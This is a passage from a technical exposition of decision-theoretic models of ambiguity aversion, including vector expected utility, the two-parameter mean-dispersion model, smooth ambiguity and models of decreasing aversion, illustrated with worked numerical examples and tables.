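Siniscalchi applies the rule to Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with a baseline probability of 1/3 for each colour and a prize worth 10 utils. He needs only one source, with ζ equal to 0 for red, 1 for black and −1 for yellow, and A is minus the absolute value of the exposure. A bet on red has no exposure, so it is worth its mean, 10/3. A bet on black has the same mean but an exposure of 10/3, so it is worth 10/3 − 10/3 = 0. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 20/3 − 10/3 = 10/3. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 20/3 because the exposures of the two colours cancel. These values match the typical preferences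 for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

In this example the premium is proportional to scale, but Siniscalchi does not require that. If A is concave and never positive, the preferences are variational, so the premium can't fall as a share of the mean when the scale rises. It can with other choices of A, such as −ln(1 + |e|) in the same urn. A bet on black for 3 utils then has a mean of 1 and a premium of 0.69. For 300 utils, the mean is 100 and the premium is only 4.6. This agent never values an act above its baseline mean, but ranks some mixtures below the acts being mixed.

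Siniscalchi also requires the adjustment to be the same when all the exposures change sign, so an act and its mirror act have the same premium. One can then work out the baseline from choices. Suppose an agent values the running gamble, with 1 util at stake, at 0.65 and its mirror act at −0.95. Half the difference is 0.8, the baseline mean of the gamble, which implies a probability of 0.1 for the bad state. The two valuations sum to −0.3, so each act has a premium of 0.15. Maxmin preferences don't determine a baseline like this. If the set C puts the probability of the bad state between 0.05 and 0.4, one can describe the gamble's value, 0.2a, as a mean of 0.8a minus a premium of 0.6a, using a baseline of 0.1, or as a mean of 0.6a minus a premium of 0.4a, using a baseline of 0.2.

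The symmetry is a problem for anyone worried about rare disasters. The mirror of the running gamble has a mean of −0.8a and can't be worth less than its worst consequence, −a, so its premium is at most 0.2a. The gamble has the same premium, so it is worth at least 0.6a. Every agent with Siniscalchi's preferences and a baseline of 0.1 therefore accepts it, at every scale. By the same argument, no agent with these preferences treats an unlikely loss as more than twice as probable as the baseline implies. Such an agent would give up at most 0.0004 utils to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200, while a multiplier agent with θ = 10 would give up about 62.

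The four rules compare as follows:

| Preferences | Premium ρ(d) | Premium's share as scale rises |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | largest value of −Σ q(s) d(s) over q in C | constant |
| Variational | largest value of −Σ q(s) d(s) − c(q) over all q | constant or rising |
| Multiplier | θ ln Σ p(s) exp(−d(s)/θ) | rising |
| Vector expected utility | −A(e₁, e₂, …) | depends on A |

### Why a plain variance penalty fails

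For small gambles the multiplier premium is close to the variance of the utilities divided by 2θ. In the running gamble for 1 util, this approximation gives 0.018 and the exact premium is 0.019. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean therefore looks like a natural shortcut, and people have long used it in finance and more recently in machine learning:

V(f) = μ(f) − λ Var(f).

With λ = 0.1, an agent scores the running gamble at 0.8a − 0.036a² and accepts it when a is below about 22 utils, which seems reasonable. But the same agent would turn down a free gamble with an even chance of 0 or 100 utils, even though it can't leave them worse off. The gamble has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so it scores 50 − 250 = −200, while a sure 0 scores 0.

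This violates monotonicity, the axiom that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Raising the utility in state s by a small amount ε changes the score by approximately

p(s) [1 − 2λ(u(f(s)) − μ(f))] ε.

This is negative once the result in state s exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is 5 utils here. Beyond that point, improving the good outcome raises the variance penalty more than it raises the mean. In the even chance of 0 or x, the score therefore starts to fall when x passes 10.

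The variational formula suggests a repair. The variance rule turns out to be the minimum of

Σ q(s) u(f(s)) + (1/(4λ)) Σ (q(s) − p(s))²/p(s)

over all weights q that add up to 1, including negative ones. For the even chance of 0 or 100, the minimum puts a weight of −4.5 on winning and 5.5 on not winning. A negative weight on winning makes a larger prize count against the bet. Variational preferences allow only genuine probabilities, so no weight can fall below zero. With that restriction the minimum puts a weight of 0 on winning, and the bet is worth 2.5 utils, more than the sure 0. For prizes up to 10 utils the repaired rule gives the same scores as the variance penalty, and for larger prizes the value stays at 2.5. Strzalecki counts mean-variance preferences among the variational ones, but this holds only where the variance rule respects monotonicity.

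Another option is to replace the variance with the standard deviation. *Mean-Variance Utility* derives this form by requiring constant proportional risk aversion as well as constant absolute risk aversion. The even chance of 0 or 100 then scores 50 − 50k, where k is the weight on the standard deviation, and this is positive for any k below 1. But the weight has to be much smaller when prizes are unlikely. A 1 percent chance of 100 utils has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95, so an agent with k above about 0.1 would rather have nothing. With this problem in mind, Chambers and colleagues scale their dispersion measure to the largest multiple that one can subtract from the mean without ever penalising an improvement. The premium is still proportional to scale, so the agent can't accept the running gamble when it is small and refuse it when it is large.

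### Dislike of spread without dislike of ambiguity

Someone may dislike spread in their utilities for reasons unrelated to unknown probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob each face the running gamble in dollars, winning or losing *a* dollars with a baseline probability of 0.1 for the loss. Ann values every dollar equally and has multiplier preferences with θ = 10. Bob has no aversion to ambiguity and follows expected utility, with the utility function −e^(−x/10) for x dollars. Both rank gambles by the average of −e^(−x/10), so they always make the same choice, and both refuse the gamble when *a* is above $22.

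Their choices differ once they know that the probability of the loss is 0.1. Ann then accepts the gamble at every size because she is neutral towards known risks, while Bob still refuses it above $22. Strzalecki shows more generally that no pattern of choices can distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility when every option depends only on events without given probabilities.

Strzalecki's main theorem explains the overlap. Given at least three states that matter to the agent and a technical continuity condition, the variational preferences that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle are exactly the multiplier preferences. Ellsberg's typical subjects violate that principle in the three-colour problem. If the states are the three colours, a multiplier agent with a baseline of 1/3 for each must value a bet on red and a bet on black equally, because both have the same baseline probability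 of winning. Siniscalchi's agent can distinguish them because the adjustment depends on which states pay, not just on how likely they are. A multiplier agent can make the typical choices only if we describe the problem differently, with the possible mixes of balls as the states, so that each bet has a known chance of winning in each state.

The two-urn problem includes the necessary comparison with known chances. With θ = 10 and a prize of 1 util, a multiplier agent values a bet on either colour from Urn I at about 0.488 and a bet on Urn II at 0.5. Strzalecki proposes using the two urns to measure the parameters separately. The experimenter first finds the sure sum of money that a person considers equal to a bet on Urn II, which shows how quickly the value of extra money declines for that person. The sure sum they consider equal to a bet on Urn I then determines θ. Knowing that someone refuses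 the running gamble at $100 would not be enough to estimate θ, since both Ann and Bob refuse it.

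## A premium that falls as the agent is better off: the two-parameter model

In Grant and Polak's class, the ambiguity premium does not depend on how well off the agent is. Chambers and colleagues drop this restriction. Their model still summarises an act by its mean and a single measure of dispersion, but the premium for a given dispersion can change with the mean.

### Perceiving ambiguity and disliking it

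Chambers and colleagues find a constant premium plausible if the maxmin set C contains only the probabilities an agent thinks possible. But C may also reflect the agent's dislike of ambiguity, and they think this dislike could fade as average prospects improve, just as richer people tend to worry less about a given monetary risk.

One of their illustrations is an agent who considers every probability possible but gives the worst case only limited weight. With a weight ε between 0 and 1, the agent values an act by

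V(f) = (1 − ε) μ(f) + ε × (utility of the worst consequence).

This is a maxmin rule with a set C smaller than the set of probabilities the agent considers possible. Suppose the baseline probability of the bad state in the running gamble is 0.1. If ε = 0.5, the probability of the bad state ranges from 0.05 to 0.55 in C, and the gamble for 1 util is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1. If ε falls to 0.25 once the agent is better off, the probability ranges only from 0.075 to 0.325, and the gamble is worth 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.35 more than declining. The agent now accepts, although it has learned nothing about the bad state.

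The comparison with wealth gives only weak support for the idea that the premium should fall as the agent becomes better off. In expected utility theory, richer people take more monetary risks because of the shape of their utility function for money. Utils already account for that, so when the probabilities are known, a gap of 1 util matters equally at every level. A premium that falls in utils therefore needs a further explanation, specific to unknown probabilities. One might be that better-off agents have a cushion against bad results. But the premium could also rise as the agent becomes better off, since a person with little left to lose might not care that the odds are unknown until they have something to protect. The model allows for both patterns.

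### The formula

Chambers and colleagues value an act by

V(f) = φ(μ, ρ),

where μ is the act's mean utility under the baseline probability, ρ measures the dispersion of its utilities, and φ turns these two numbers into the utility of the certainty equivalent. The ambiguity premium is μ − φ(μ, ρ).

The dispersion measure is never negative and has four properties, in which u and v stand for utility profiles:

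- Homogeneity: ρ(λu) = λρ(u) for any λ ≥ 0. Doubling every utility doubles the dispersion.
- Sub-additivity: ρ(u + v) ≤ ρ(u) + ρ(v). Adding two profiles together can cancel some of their dispersion but can't create more.
- Translation invariance: ρ(u + k) = ρ(u). Adding k utils in every state makes no difference.
- Symmetry: ρ(−u) = ρ(u). An unusually bad result adds as much dispersion as an equally unusual good one.

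The standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean) both have all four properties. For the running gamble, the mean absolute deviation is 0.9 × 0.2a + 0.1 × 1.8a = 0.36a.

The function φ is continuous, rises with the mean and never rises with dispersion. It satisfies φ(μ, 0) = μ, so a sure thing is worth its own utility. Together, φ and ρ must satisfy monotonicity, meaning that improving a result never lowers an act's value. Chambers and colleagues note that an earlier model with a varying premium, Larry Epstein's generalised mean-variance preferences of 1985, violates monotonicity.

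The dispersion ρ is homogeneous, so doubling a gamble doubles ρ, but φ can make the premium more or less than double.

### Complementary acts and the baseline probability

When the premium varies with the mean, half the difference between an agent's valuations of the running gamble and its mirror act no longer gives the gamble's baseline mean. The gamble for 1 util has a mean of 0.8 and its mirror act has a mean of −0.8, so their premiums may differ.

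Chambers and colleagues solve the problem with Siniscalchi's idea of complementary acts. Two acts are complementary if mixing them half and half gives the same consequence in every state. Bets on red and on black from Urn I are complementary. The running gamble, (1, −1), is complementary to any act of the form (−1 + k, 1 + k), because their even mixture gives k/2 utils in both states.

By symmetry and translation invariance, complementary acts have the same dispersion, so the agent prefers whichever has the higher mean. This lets us find the baseline without knowing φ. We take the mirror act, (−1, 1), and add the same utility in both states until the agent is indifferent between it and the gamble. Suppose this takes 1.6 utils, which gives the act (0.6, 2.6). The two acts then have the same mean, and because their even mixture is a sure 0.8 utils, that mean is 0.8. If b is the probability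 of the bad state, the gamble's mean is 1 − 2b, so b = 0.1.

The answers from different gambles fit a single probability only if the agent's preferences satisfy Siniscalchi's axiom of complementary independence. Suppose the agent finds f at least as good as its complement f̄, and g at least as good as its complement ḡ. Then any mixture of f and g must be at least as good as the same mixture of f̄ and ḡ. Siniscalchi points out that this axiom does not require a constant premium. He sketches a rule that combines the mean and the ambiguity adjustment more flexibly than by adding them, but leaves its development to later work.

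### An axiom for acts with the same mean

The premium can vary because Chambers and colleagues apply certainty independence only to some pairs of acts. Their version, common-mean certainty independence, requires that for all acts f and g *with the same mean*, every sure thing x and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

f ≿ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)x ≿ αg + (1 − α)x.

Complementary acts reveal whether two acts have the same mean, so the axiom refers only to choices.

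The agent's ranking of two acts with the same mean depends only on their dispersion. The axiom requires this ranking to stay the same when both acts are rescaled or shifted by the same amount in every state. It doesn't apply to an act and its certainty equivalent when the premium is positive, because the act then has the higher mean. An agent can therefore be indifferent between the two but prefer the act once both are 1 util better in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom and weak certainty independence both rule this out.

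The new axiom is stricter than weak certainty independence about how agents respond to scale. Multiplier preferences can violate it. A multiplier agent ranks acts with the same mean roughly by their variance when the stakes are small, but mostly by their worst consequence when the stakes are large, so multiplying two acts by 1,000 can reverse their order. The two-parameter model therefore excludes some variational preferences, including some multiplier preferences.

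Chambers and colleagues also require the preference for mixtures only between acts with the same mean. They prove that an agent's preferences fit the formula exactly when they satisfy these axioms, complementary independence, and the standard axioms on ranking, continuity and dominance. They assume a best and a worst consequence, which lets them scale utilities from −1 to 1.

### Decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion

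To define ambiguity aversion that decreases as the agent becomes better off, Chambers and colleagues first call an act f at least as dispersed as an act g if g is a mixture of f with a sure thing. Suppose we mix each of these acts with the same sure thing x, in the same proportion, and the agent finds the mixture containing f at least as good as the one containing g. The agent has decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion if this ranking always still holds when a sure thing y that is at least as good as x replaces x. Becoming better off then never makes the agent switch from the more dispersed act to the less dispersed one. Aversion is increasing if the ranking always still holds when y is at most as good as x, and constant if it is both decreasing and increasing. "Better off" here means having more utils, which is not the same as having more money.

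When φ is smooth, the definition is equivalent to a condition on its derivatives. Write φ₁ and φ₂ for the derivatives of φ with respect to the mean and the dispersion, φ₁₁ for the second derivative with respect to the mean, and φ₁₂ for the rate at which φ₂ changes as the mean rises. The condition is

−φ₁₁/φ₁ ≤ φ₁₂/(−φ₂).

The left side is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra util of mean falls as the mean rises, and it has the same form as the standard measure of absolute risk aversion. The right side is the proportional rate at which the harm from an extra unit of dispersion falls as the mean rises. The ratio −φ₂/φ₁ is the amount of mean the agent would give up to remove one unit of dispersion. Differentiating it with respect to μ shows that the condition holds exactly when the ratio never rises with the mean.

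It follows that the premium can't rise with the mean either. Let c be the certainty equivalent of f. The agent is indifferent between f and c, and f is the more dispersed of the two. With k more utils in every state, the agent must find f at least as good as c, so

φ(μ + k, ρ) ≥ φ(μ, ρ) + k.

Subtracting both sides from μ + k shows that the premium is no larger at the higher mean than at the lower one. The definition is stronger than this result because it also covers choices between two uncertain acts.

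### A premium that more than halves

Chambers and colleagues give an example in which ρ is the mean absolute deviation and

φ(μ, ρ) = μ − κ(μ) log(1 + ρ).

The weight κ falls at an increasing rate, from 1/4 when the mean is −1 to 0 when it is 1. With a constant weight of 1/4, this would be a rule that Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul introduced in 2009, whose premium does not depend on level. One weight that meets the conditions is

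κ(μ) = 1/4 − (μ + 1)/16 − (μ + 1)²/32.

Suppose an act has two states, each with a baseline probability of ½, and their utilities are 0.4 above and 0.4 below the mean. The dispersion is 0.4, and log 1.4 is about 0.336.

| Profile | Mean | Weight κ | Premium | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.9) | −0.5 | 0.211 | 0.071 | −0.571 |
| (0.4, −0.4) | 0 | 0.156 | 0.053 | −0.053 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.029 | 0.471 |

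When offered a sure thing worth 0.05 utils less than the act's mean, the agent takes it if the mean is −0.5 but keeps the act if the mean is 0.5, a pair of choices that no agent in Grant and Polak's class could make.

The rule also satisfies monotonicity. Improving the result in one state raises the mean absolute deviation by at most twice the increase in the mean, and each unit of deviation lowers the act's value by at most 1/4. The act's value therefore rises by at least half the increase in the mean.

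### Choosing in two steps

Because the agent has only two numbers to consider, it can make a decision in two steps, as in standard portfolio theory. It first finds the available act with the least dispersion for each possible mean. These acts form the efficient frontier. It then chooses the act on the frontier with the highest φ.

Suppose the agent from the example can do nothing or choose one of four acts, each with two states of baseline probability ½. The last two columns show how much better each act is than doing nothing, for an agent who starts at −0.5 and one who starts at 0.5.

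| Act | Added mean | Dispersion | Net gain from −0.5 | Net gain from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.019 | 0.024 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.027 | 0.021 |

The first step eliminates B and D at either starting point. In the second step, the worse-off agent chooses A and the better-off agent chooses C.

Chambers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to investors. Those who share a baseline and a measure of dispersion but differ in φ hold risky assets in the same proportions and differ only in how much they keep in a safe asset. Chambers and colleagues also show that if the frontier is a straight line and aversion is decreasing, a uniform loss of k utils lowers the mean of the chosen act by at least k, because the agent suffers the loss and may also switch to a less dispersed act.

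When the frontier is smooth, the best act is normally the one at which the extra mean from accepting one more unit of dispersion equals −φ₂/φ₁. This rule requires an agent who prefers compromises to extremes, and the agent in the logarithmic example does not. That agent values the act with mean −0.5 and dispersion 0.4 at −0.571. Mixing the act evenly with a sure −0.571 gives a mean of about −0.535 and a dispersion of 0.2, which the agent values at about −0.575. The mixture is worse than either option alone because halving the dispersion removes less than half of the penalty. Such an agent tends to take all of an investment or none of it when it can choose the size.

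By the usual definition, this agent is therefore not consistently ambiguity averse. The theorem allows this because the act and the sure thing have different means. A penalty proportional to the square of ρ can avoid the problem if its weight falls slowly enough as the mean rises.

### What symmetry rules out

Suppose one state has a baseline probability of 0.1. Act f gives the worst possible consequence, −1, in that state and 1/9 otherwise. Its complement gives the best possible consequence, 1, in that state and −1/9 otherwise. Both have a mean of 0, so every agent in the model with this baseline is indifferent between them, whatever φ and ρ are.

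Someone who is especially afraid of disasters would prefer the second act. The model can fit that choice only with a baseline above 0.1 for the rare state, so it represents extra concern about a disaster as a belief that the disaster is more likely, even if the person's best guess is 0.1.

Symmetry also restricts which sets of probabilities a maxmin agent can have. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Supplement to "Vector Expected Utility and Attitudes Toward Variation"*, proves that maxmin preferences satisfy complementary independence only if the set C is balanced around the baseline p, meaning that for every q in C, 2p − q is also in C. If C puts the bad state's probability between 0.05 and 0.4, the baseline must be the midpoint, 0.225. An agent with a baseline of 0.1 for that state can't consider any probability above 0.2, because 2p − q would then be negative.

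With three or more states, some sets have no such midpoint. An example is the set C for the agent who gives weight ε to the worst case, when ε is ½ and the baseline probability of each of three states is 1/3. Each state's probability can then rise by 1/3 from the baseline but fall by only 1/6, so C is not balanced. Chambers and colleagues use this agent as one of their motivations for a varying premium, but their model does not cover it.

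Symmetry limits caution in Siniscalchi's model even when the premium varies with level. With a baseline of 0.1, the running gamble (a, −a) is worth as much as its complement (0.6a, 2.6a), which gives at least 0.6a. The same holds at any other level, provided the utility scale is wide enough to include both acts. The premium can therefore rise as the agent becomes worse off, but never above 0.2a, and the agent accepts the gamble however badly off they are.

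## Smooth ambiguity and general models of changing aversion

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. It does not require the symmetry between an act and its mirror act that limits caution in the two-parameter model, and its premium can change with both level and scale.

### A curve over expected utilities

An agent with smooth ambiguity preferences has in mind several probabilities that might be correct, here called candidate models, and gives each one a weight. To value an act, the agent works out its expected utility under each candidate, applies an increasing curve φ to each result, and averages. In the notation of Xue (2018), in *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion*, the score of an act f is

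Σ μ(p) φ(E_p(f)), summed over all candidates p,

where E_p(f) is the expected utility of f under p, and the weights μ(p) add up to 1. The value V(f) is the sure utility with the same score.

If φ is a straight line, the agent follows expected utility, using the weighted average of the candidates as its probability. If φ is concave, it flattens as utility rises. A candidate under which the act does worse than its mean expected utility then lowers the score more than a candidate under which it does better by the same amount raises it, so the agent values the act below that mean.

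Suppose two equally weighted candidates give an act expected utilities of 9 and 1, and φ is the square root. The average of √9 and √1 is 2, which is the square root of 4, so the act is worth 4 utils. Its mean is 5, so the premium is 1. With 15 more utils in every state, the candidates give 24 and 16, and the premium falls to about 0.2. If we instead multiply the original utilities by 10, the candidates give 90 and 10, the act is worth 40, and the premium is 10. In general, when the two expected utilities are x and y, the premium is

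(√x − √y)²/4.

The shape of φ determines how the premium changes, much as the shape of u determines how risk aversion changes. When the candidates nearly agree, the premium is about half the variance of their expected utilities times −φ″/φ′, where φ′ and φ″ are the first and second derivatives of φ. For the square root, −φ″/φ′ is 1/(2t), which is 0.1 at a mean of 5 and 0.025 at a mean of 20. Xue proves that an agent with a smooth, concave φ has decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, whatever its weights, exactly when −φ″/φ′ never rises with t. Fabbri and colleagues prove the matching result for relative aversion, with −tφ″/φ′ in place of −φ″/φ′.

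The table gives the premium under three curves.

| Curve φ(t) | Candidates give 9 and 1 | Candidates give 24 and 16 | Candidates give 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −e^(−t/10) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 33.07 |
| √t | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| t + √t | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The exponential curve has constant absolute aversion. Adding 15 to all utilities multiplies every transformed value by the same number, which leaves the premium unchanged. A power curve such as the square root has constant relative aversion. Multiplying all utilities by 10 multiplies every transformed value by the same number, so the premium stays at 20 percent of the mean. With the last curve, an example from Fabbri and colleagues, the premium falls from 3.9 to 1.4 percent of the mean when the scale rises tenfold. No variational agent could behave this way, but an agent with a concave φ can do so and still like to hedge, because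 its premium also depends on the level of utility.

Power curves need a fixed zero of utility, so whoever relabels the utilities has to shift the curve as well.

### The running gamble under a power curve

Suppose an agent thinks the bad state is either certain or impossible, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and that φ(t) = −1/t, a power curve that bends more sharply than the square root. If the agent has L utils when it declines, it accepts the running gamble when

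0.9/(L + a) + 0.1/(L − a) < 1/L,

which simplifies to a < 0.8L. With 100 utils, the agent accepts the gamble for 1 util and refuses it for 90. With 1,000 utils, it accepts the gamble for 90 too.

The agent also reacts to the worst consequence. It accepts the payoffs (1, −1) whenever L is above 1.25, but accepts (2, −10), which have the same mean, only when L is above 25.

These results depend on the candidates as well as the curve. If the candidates put the probability of the bad state at 0.05 and 0.55, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the baseline is still 0.1. But the gamble's expected utility is then at most 0.1a below the status quo under either candidate, and the same agent accepts every gamble whose loss it could cover. An agent in this model is cautious only about differences between its candidates. It averages over the known chances within each one without further penalty.

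### Less pessimism or fewer probabilities

The smooth model is one way to make the premium depend on level. Xue describes all the ways consistent with a preference for mixtures, and starts with a choice that maxmin can't explain. The choice is between an act that pays $100 + t in one state and $t in the other, and a sure $45 + t. The decision maker values every dollar equally and thinks the probability of the better state is between 0.4 and 0.6. A maxmin agent values the act at $40 + t, and so takes the sure sum at every t. Someone who is less wary when better off might take the sure sum when t is 0 and the act when t is 1,000.

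Xue's weighted maxmin rule allows this. It takes a weighted average of an act's lowest and highest expected utilities over a fixed set D, as Ghirardato and colleagues' invariant biseparable preferences do, but it lets λ, the weight on the lowest, change with level and scale. In the example, the act is worth 60 − 20λ + t, so the agent switches to it once λ falls below 0.75.

Xue's other rule, the variant constraint rule, values an act by its lowest expected utility over all probabilities within some distance of a central set K. The distance depends on the act. If K contains only the probability 0.5 and the agent considers probabilities down to 0.5 − r, the act is worth 50 − 100r + t, and the agent switches to it once r falls below 0.05. Hill's rule, under which the set of probabilities widens as the stakes rise, is a special case.

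Xue proves that an agent who satisfies decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, a preference for mixtures and the other standard axioms fits both rules, with a λ and a distance that never rise with level. The rules suggest different explanations. A better-off agent becomes less pessimistic about a fixed range of possibilities under weighted maxmin, but considers fewer possibilities under the variant constraint rule. No choice between acts can show which explanation is correct.

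The set D is not unique either, because one can enlarge it and adjust λ without changing the value of any act. Even an expected utility agent fits the weighted maxmin rule with a large D and a suitable λ. Xue therefore uses the smallest set D and the largest set K that fit an agent's choices. For multiplier preferences, D contains every probability that assigns zero to all events to which the baseline assigns zero, while K contains only the baseline. With θ = 10, the weight on the worst case of the running gamble is 0.11 when 1 util is at stake, 0.25 when 10 are and 0.88 when 100 are. This weight doesn't change with the level of utility.

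Xue's definition of decreasing aversion is weaker than Chambers and colleagues', because it compares an uncertain act only with sure things. If the agent finds the act at least as good as a sure thing, this must remain true when both improve by the same amount in every state. The definition still limits how the agent can respond to scale. At very low levels, the premium stops depending on level. The agent then behaves like one with variational preferences, so the premium can't fall as a share of the gamble when the scale rises.

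The premium for the curve t + √t falls as a share of the mean. This does not contradict Xue's result, because Xue assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad, while the square root requires utility to have a lower bound.

### Decreasing aversion without a preference for mixtures

Fabbri and colleagues don't assume unlimited utilities or a preference for mixtures, which economists call convexity. In their general setting, decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion is equivalent to constant superadditivity:

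V(f + k) ≥ V(f) + k for every k ≥ 0.

The mean rises by exactly k, so this says that the premium never rises with level. For relative aversion they set the utility of the worst possible outcome to 0 and scale from there. Decreasing relative aversion is then equivalent to positive superhomogeneity:

V(γf) ≤ γV(f) for every γ between 0 and 1.

Shrinking the act to a fraction γ of its size thus leaves at least a fraction γ of the premium.

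The borderline case of constant relative aversion includes the confidence preferences that Alain Chateauneuf and José Faro introduced in 2009. An agent with these preferences assigns each probability q a degree of confidence d(q), which is at most 1, and values an act by

V(f) = min over q of E_q(f)/d(q).

A variational agent adds a positive number to the expected utility under an implausible probability, whereas this agent divides that expected utility by the probability's confidence, which is small. Suppose an act's expected utility is 5 under the baseline, which has confidence 1, and 2 under an alternative with confidence ½. The act is worth the lower of 5/1 = 5 and 2/½ = 4, so the premium is 1. Multiplying the utilities by 10 gives 50 and 40, and the premium rises to 10. Adding 15 to the original utilities in every state gives 20 and 34, and the premium disappears. In general, adding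 k to the utility in every state raises each term by k/d(q), where d(q) is the confidence in q. This is at least k because confidence is at most 1, so these preferences also have decreasing absolute aversion.

Without a preference for mixtures, taking the minimum over probabilities is no longer enough. Fabbri and colleagues represent decreasing absolute aversion by

V(f) = max over c in C(f) of min over q of [E_q(f) + c(q)],

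where C(f) is a collection of cost functions. One can read this as a game between two sides of the same person. Optimism picks a cost function, and Pessimism then picks the worst probability given those costs. The collection grows when an act improves in every state, which gives Optimism more to choose from. For decreasing relative aversion, a similar formula uses growing collections of confidence functions.

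This generality lets the theory describe people who sometimes prefer an ambiguous act to a hedge. Fabbri and colleagues also cite the Machina paradoxes, examples that Mark Machina published in 2009 and critics have used against convex models of ambiguity aversion.

The drawback is that "decreasing aversion" no longer implies aversion. In one of their examples, two people meet the definition of decreasing relative ambiguity aversion but still prefer to bet against each other. They share the same beliefs, and each owns 0.5 units of a good in both of two states. They can trade so that one has (0.4, 0.6) and the other (0.6, 0.4). The trade is purely a bet, because it leaves the total in each state unchanged. Yet both value their new position at 0.512 and their old one at 0.5. For these acts, their valuation follows the smooth formula, with ¼ and ¾ as the candidate probabilities of the first state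 and the curve e^(10t), which gets steeper as utility rises.

If absolute aversion is decreasing and relative aversion is increasing, at least one of them strictly, this can't happen. Under some smoothness conditions, Fabbri and colleagues show that such people gain nothing by betting with each other when the total is certain and they share at least one belief.

### Changed attitudes or changed beliefs

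An experiment by Baillon and Placido, in which ambiguity aversion tended to fall as people became better off, prompted much of this work. But a smaller premium at a higher level need not mean that someone minds ambiguity less, because their beliefs may have changed instead. The square-root agent values the act with candidate utilities 9 and 1 at 4, and the act with 24 and 16 at 19.8. An agent with the fixed exponential curve −e^(−t/10) would give the same two values if its weight on the more favourable candidate rose from 0.47 to 0.57.

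Swapping the candidates' results, so that the first gives 16 and the second 24, distinguishes the two agents. The square-root agent values the new act the same as the old one, but the other agent values it less, because the candidate it now trusts more gives the worse result.

Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, turns this kind of comparison into a general method. Both the weights and the curve φ can depend on v, the value of the act. Each candidate model covers its own group of states, so seeing which state occurs reveals which candidate was correct. The method starts with small transfers of utility between two states in the same group. If the agent is indifferent to such transfers in both directions, the rate of exchange reveals the states' relative probabilities. Transfers between groups reveal the weights and the curvature of φ, because the compensation the agent requires depends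 on both. Repeating the measurements at other levels of v shows which of them has changed. The method needs a suitably curved φ, because if φ were a straight line, the agent would also be indifferent in both directions to transfers between groups, and the groups could not be told apart.

In *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) leaves the two causes together and asks only how the weight of an event changes with level. The model applies Choquet expected utility with a different capacity at each level. For an agent with a preference for mixtures among equally good acts, it becomes a maxmin rule whose set of probabilities depends on the value of the act itself:

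V(f) = min over q in C_v of E_q(f), where v = V(f).

The value appears on both sides, so one has to solve for it. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and at level v the highest probability in the set for the bad state is 0.6 − 0.4v. With a status quo of 0.5 and a gamble for 0.1, the equation is

v = 0.6 − 0.2(0.6 − 0.4v),

which gives v = 0.522, so the agent accepts. With a status quo of 0.2, the gamble is worth 0.196 and the agent refuses. If the set changed too quickly with v, an act could have two values. Ozbek shows that this can't happen when the weights of events change more slowly than the level itself.

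An experimenter can find the weight of an event at level v by looking for a bet that gains x if the event happens, loses y if it doesn't, and leaves the agent at v. The weight is then y/(x + y). Ozbek proves that if adding a constant to an act always changes its value by that constant, then these weights are the same at every level.

Although this agent responds to level, its choice between a gamble and a sure status quo doesn't depend on the gamble's scale. An act is at least as good as a sure v exactly when it passes the test with the set for v. If b is the highest probability in that set for the bad state, the running gamble's lowest expected utility is v + (1 − 2b)a, which is above v only if b is below 1/2, whatever the size of a. So, unlike the smooth agent with φ(t) = −1/t, this agent can't accept the gamble for a small amount and refuse it for a larger one from the same starting point.

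### Why "richer" is not "better off in utils"

All these definitions add the same utility in every state, which extra money usually doesn't do. For a risk-averse person, an extra $1,000 adds more utility after a loss than after a gain, so it raises the overall level of utility and also narrows the differences in utility between states.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci therefore define changing ambiguity aversion in terms of wealth. As Xue explains it, a person's ambiguity aversion decreases if, at any two levels of wealth, they are more ambiguity averse at the lower one. Whenever they prefer an act to a lottery with known odds at the lower level, they must also prefer it at the higher one. But the act can itself be a lottery with known odds, so the definition requires the person to rank known lotteries the same way at every level of wealth, which is constant absolute risk aversion.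 The definition can't be used to classify someone who takes more known risks as they become richer.

Only exponential and linear utility functions satisfy this requirement. For each of them, the effect of wealth on utils determines what decreasing ambiguity aversion means:

| Attitude to known risks | Utility of $x, with ρ > 0 | Effect of $W more | Ambiguity aversion decreases with wealth if |
|---|---|---|---|
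| Averse | −e^(−ρx) | multiplies utils by e^(−ρW) | V(γf) ≥ γV(f) for γ between 0 and 1 |
| Neutral | x | adds W utils | V(f + k) ≥ V(f) + k for k > 0 |
| Seeking | e^(ρx) | multiplies utils by e^(ρW) | V(γf) ≥ γV(f) for γ > 1 |

Reversing the inequality gives increasing aversion, and replacing it with an equality gives constant aversion. In the top row, utilities are negative, so extra wealth shrinks them towards zero, their upper limit.

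A maxmin agent satisfies all three conditions with equality, so its ambiguity aversion is constant in wealth too. Under variational preferences, the premium does not depend on the level of utils, but how ambiguity aversion changes with wealth depends on the attitude to risk. The premium's share can only stay constant or rise with scale, so aversion can't increase with wealth for a risk-averse person or decrease with wealth for a risk-seeking one.

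The difference can be large. Suppose a multiplier agent with θ = 10 and u(x) = −100e^(−x/100) can win $100 by drawing red from Ellsberg's unknown urn. The agent finds this bet as good as a sure $7 if it has no other wealth, and as good as a sure $29 if it already has $200. It values the same bet on the known urn at $38 in both cases. The extra $200 therefore cuts the gap between its valuations of the two bets from $31 to $9, even though its ambiguity aversion is constant in utils.

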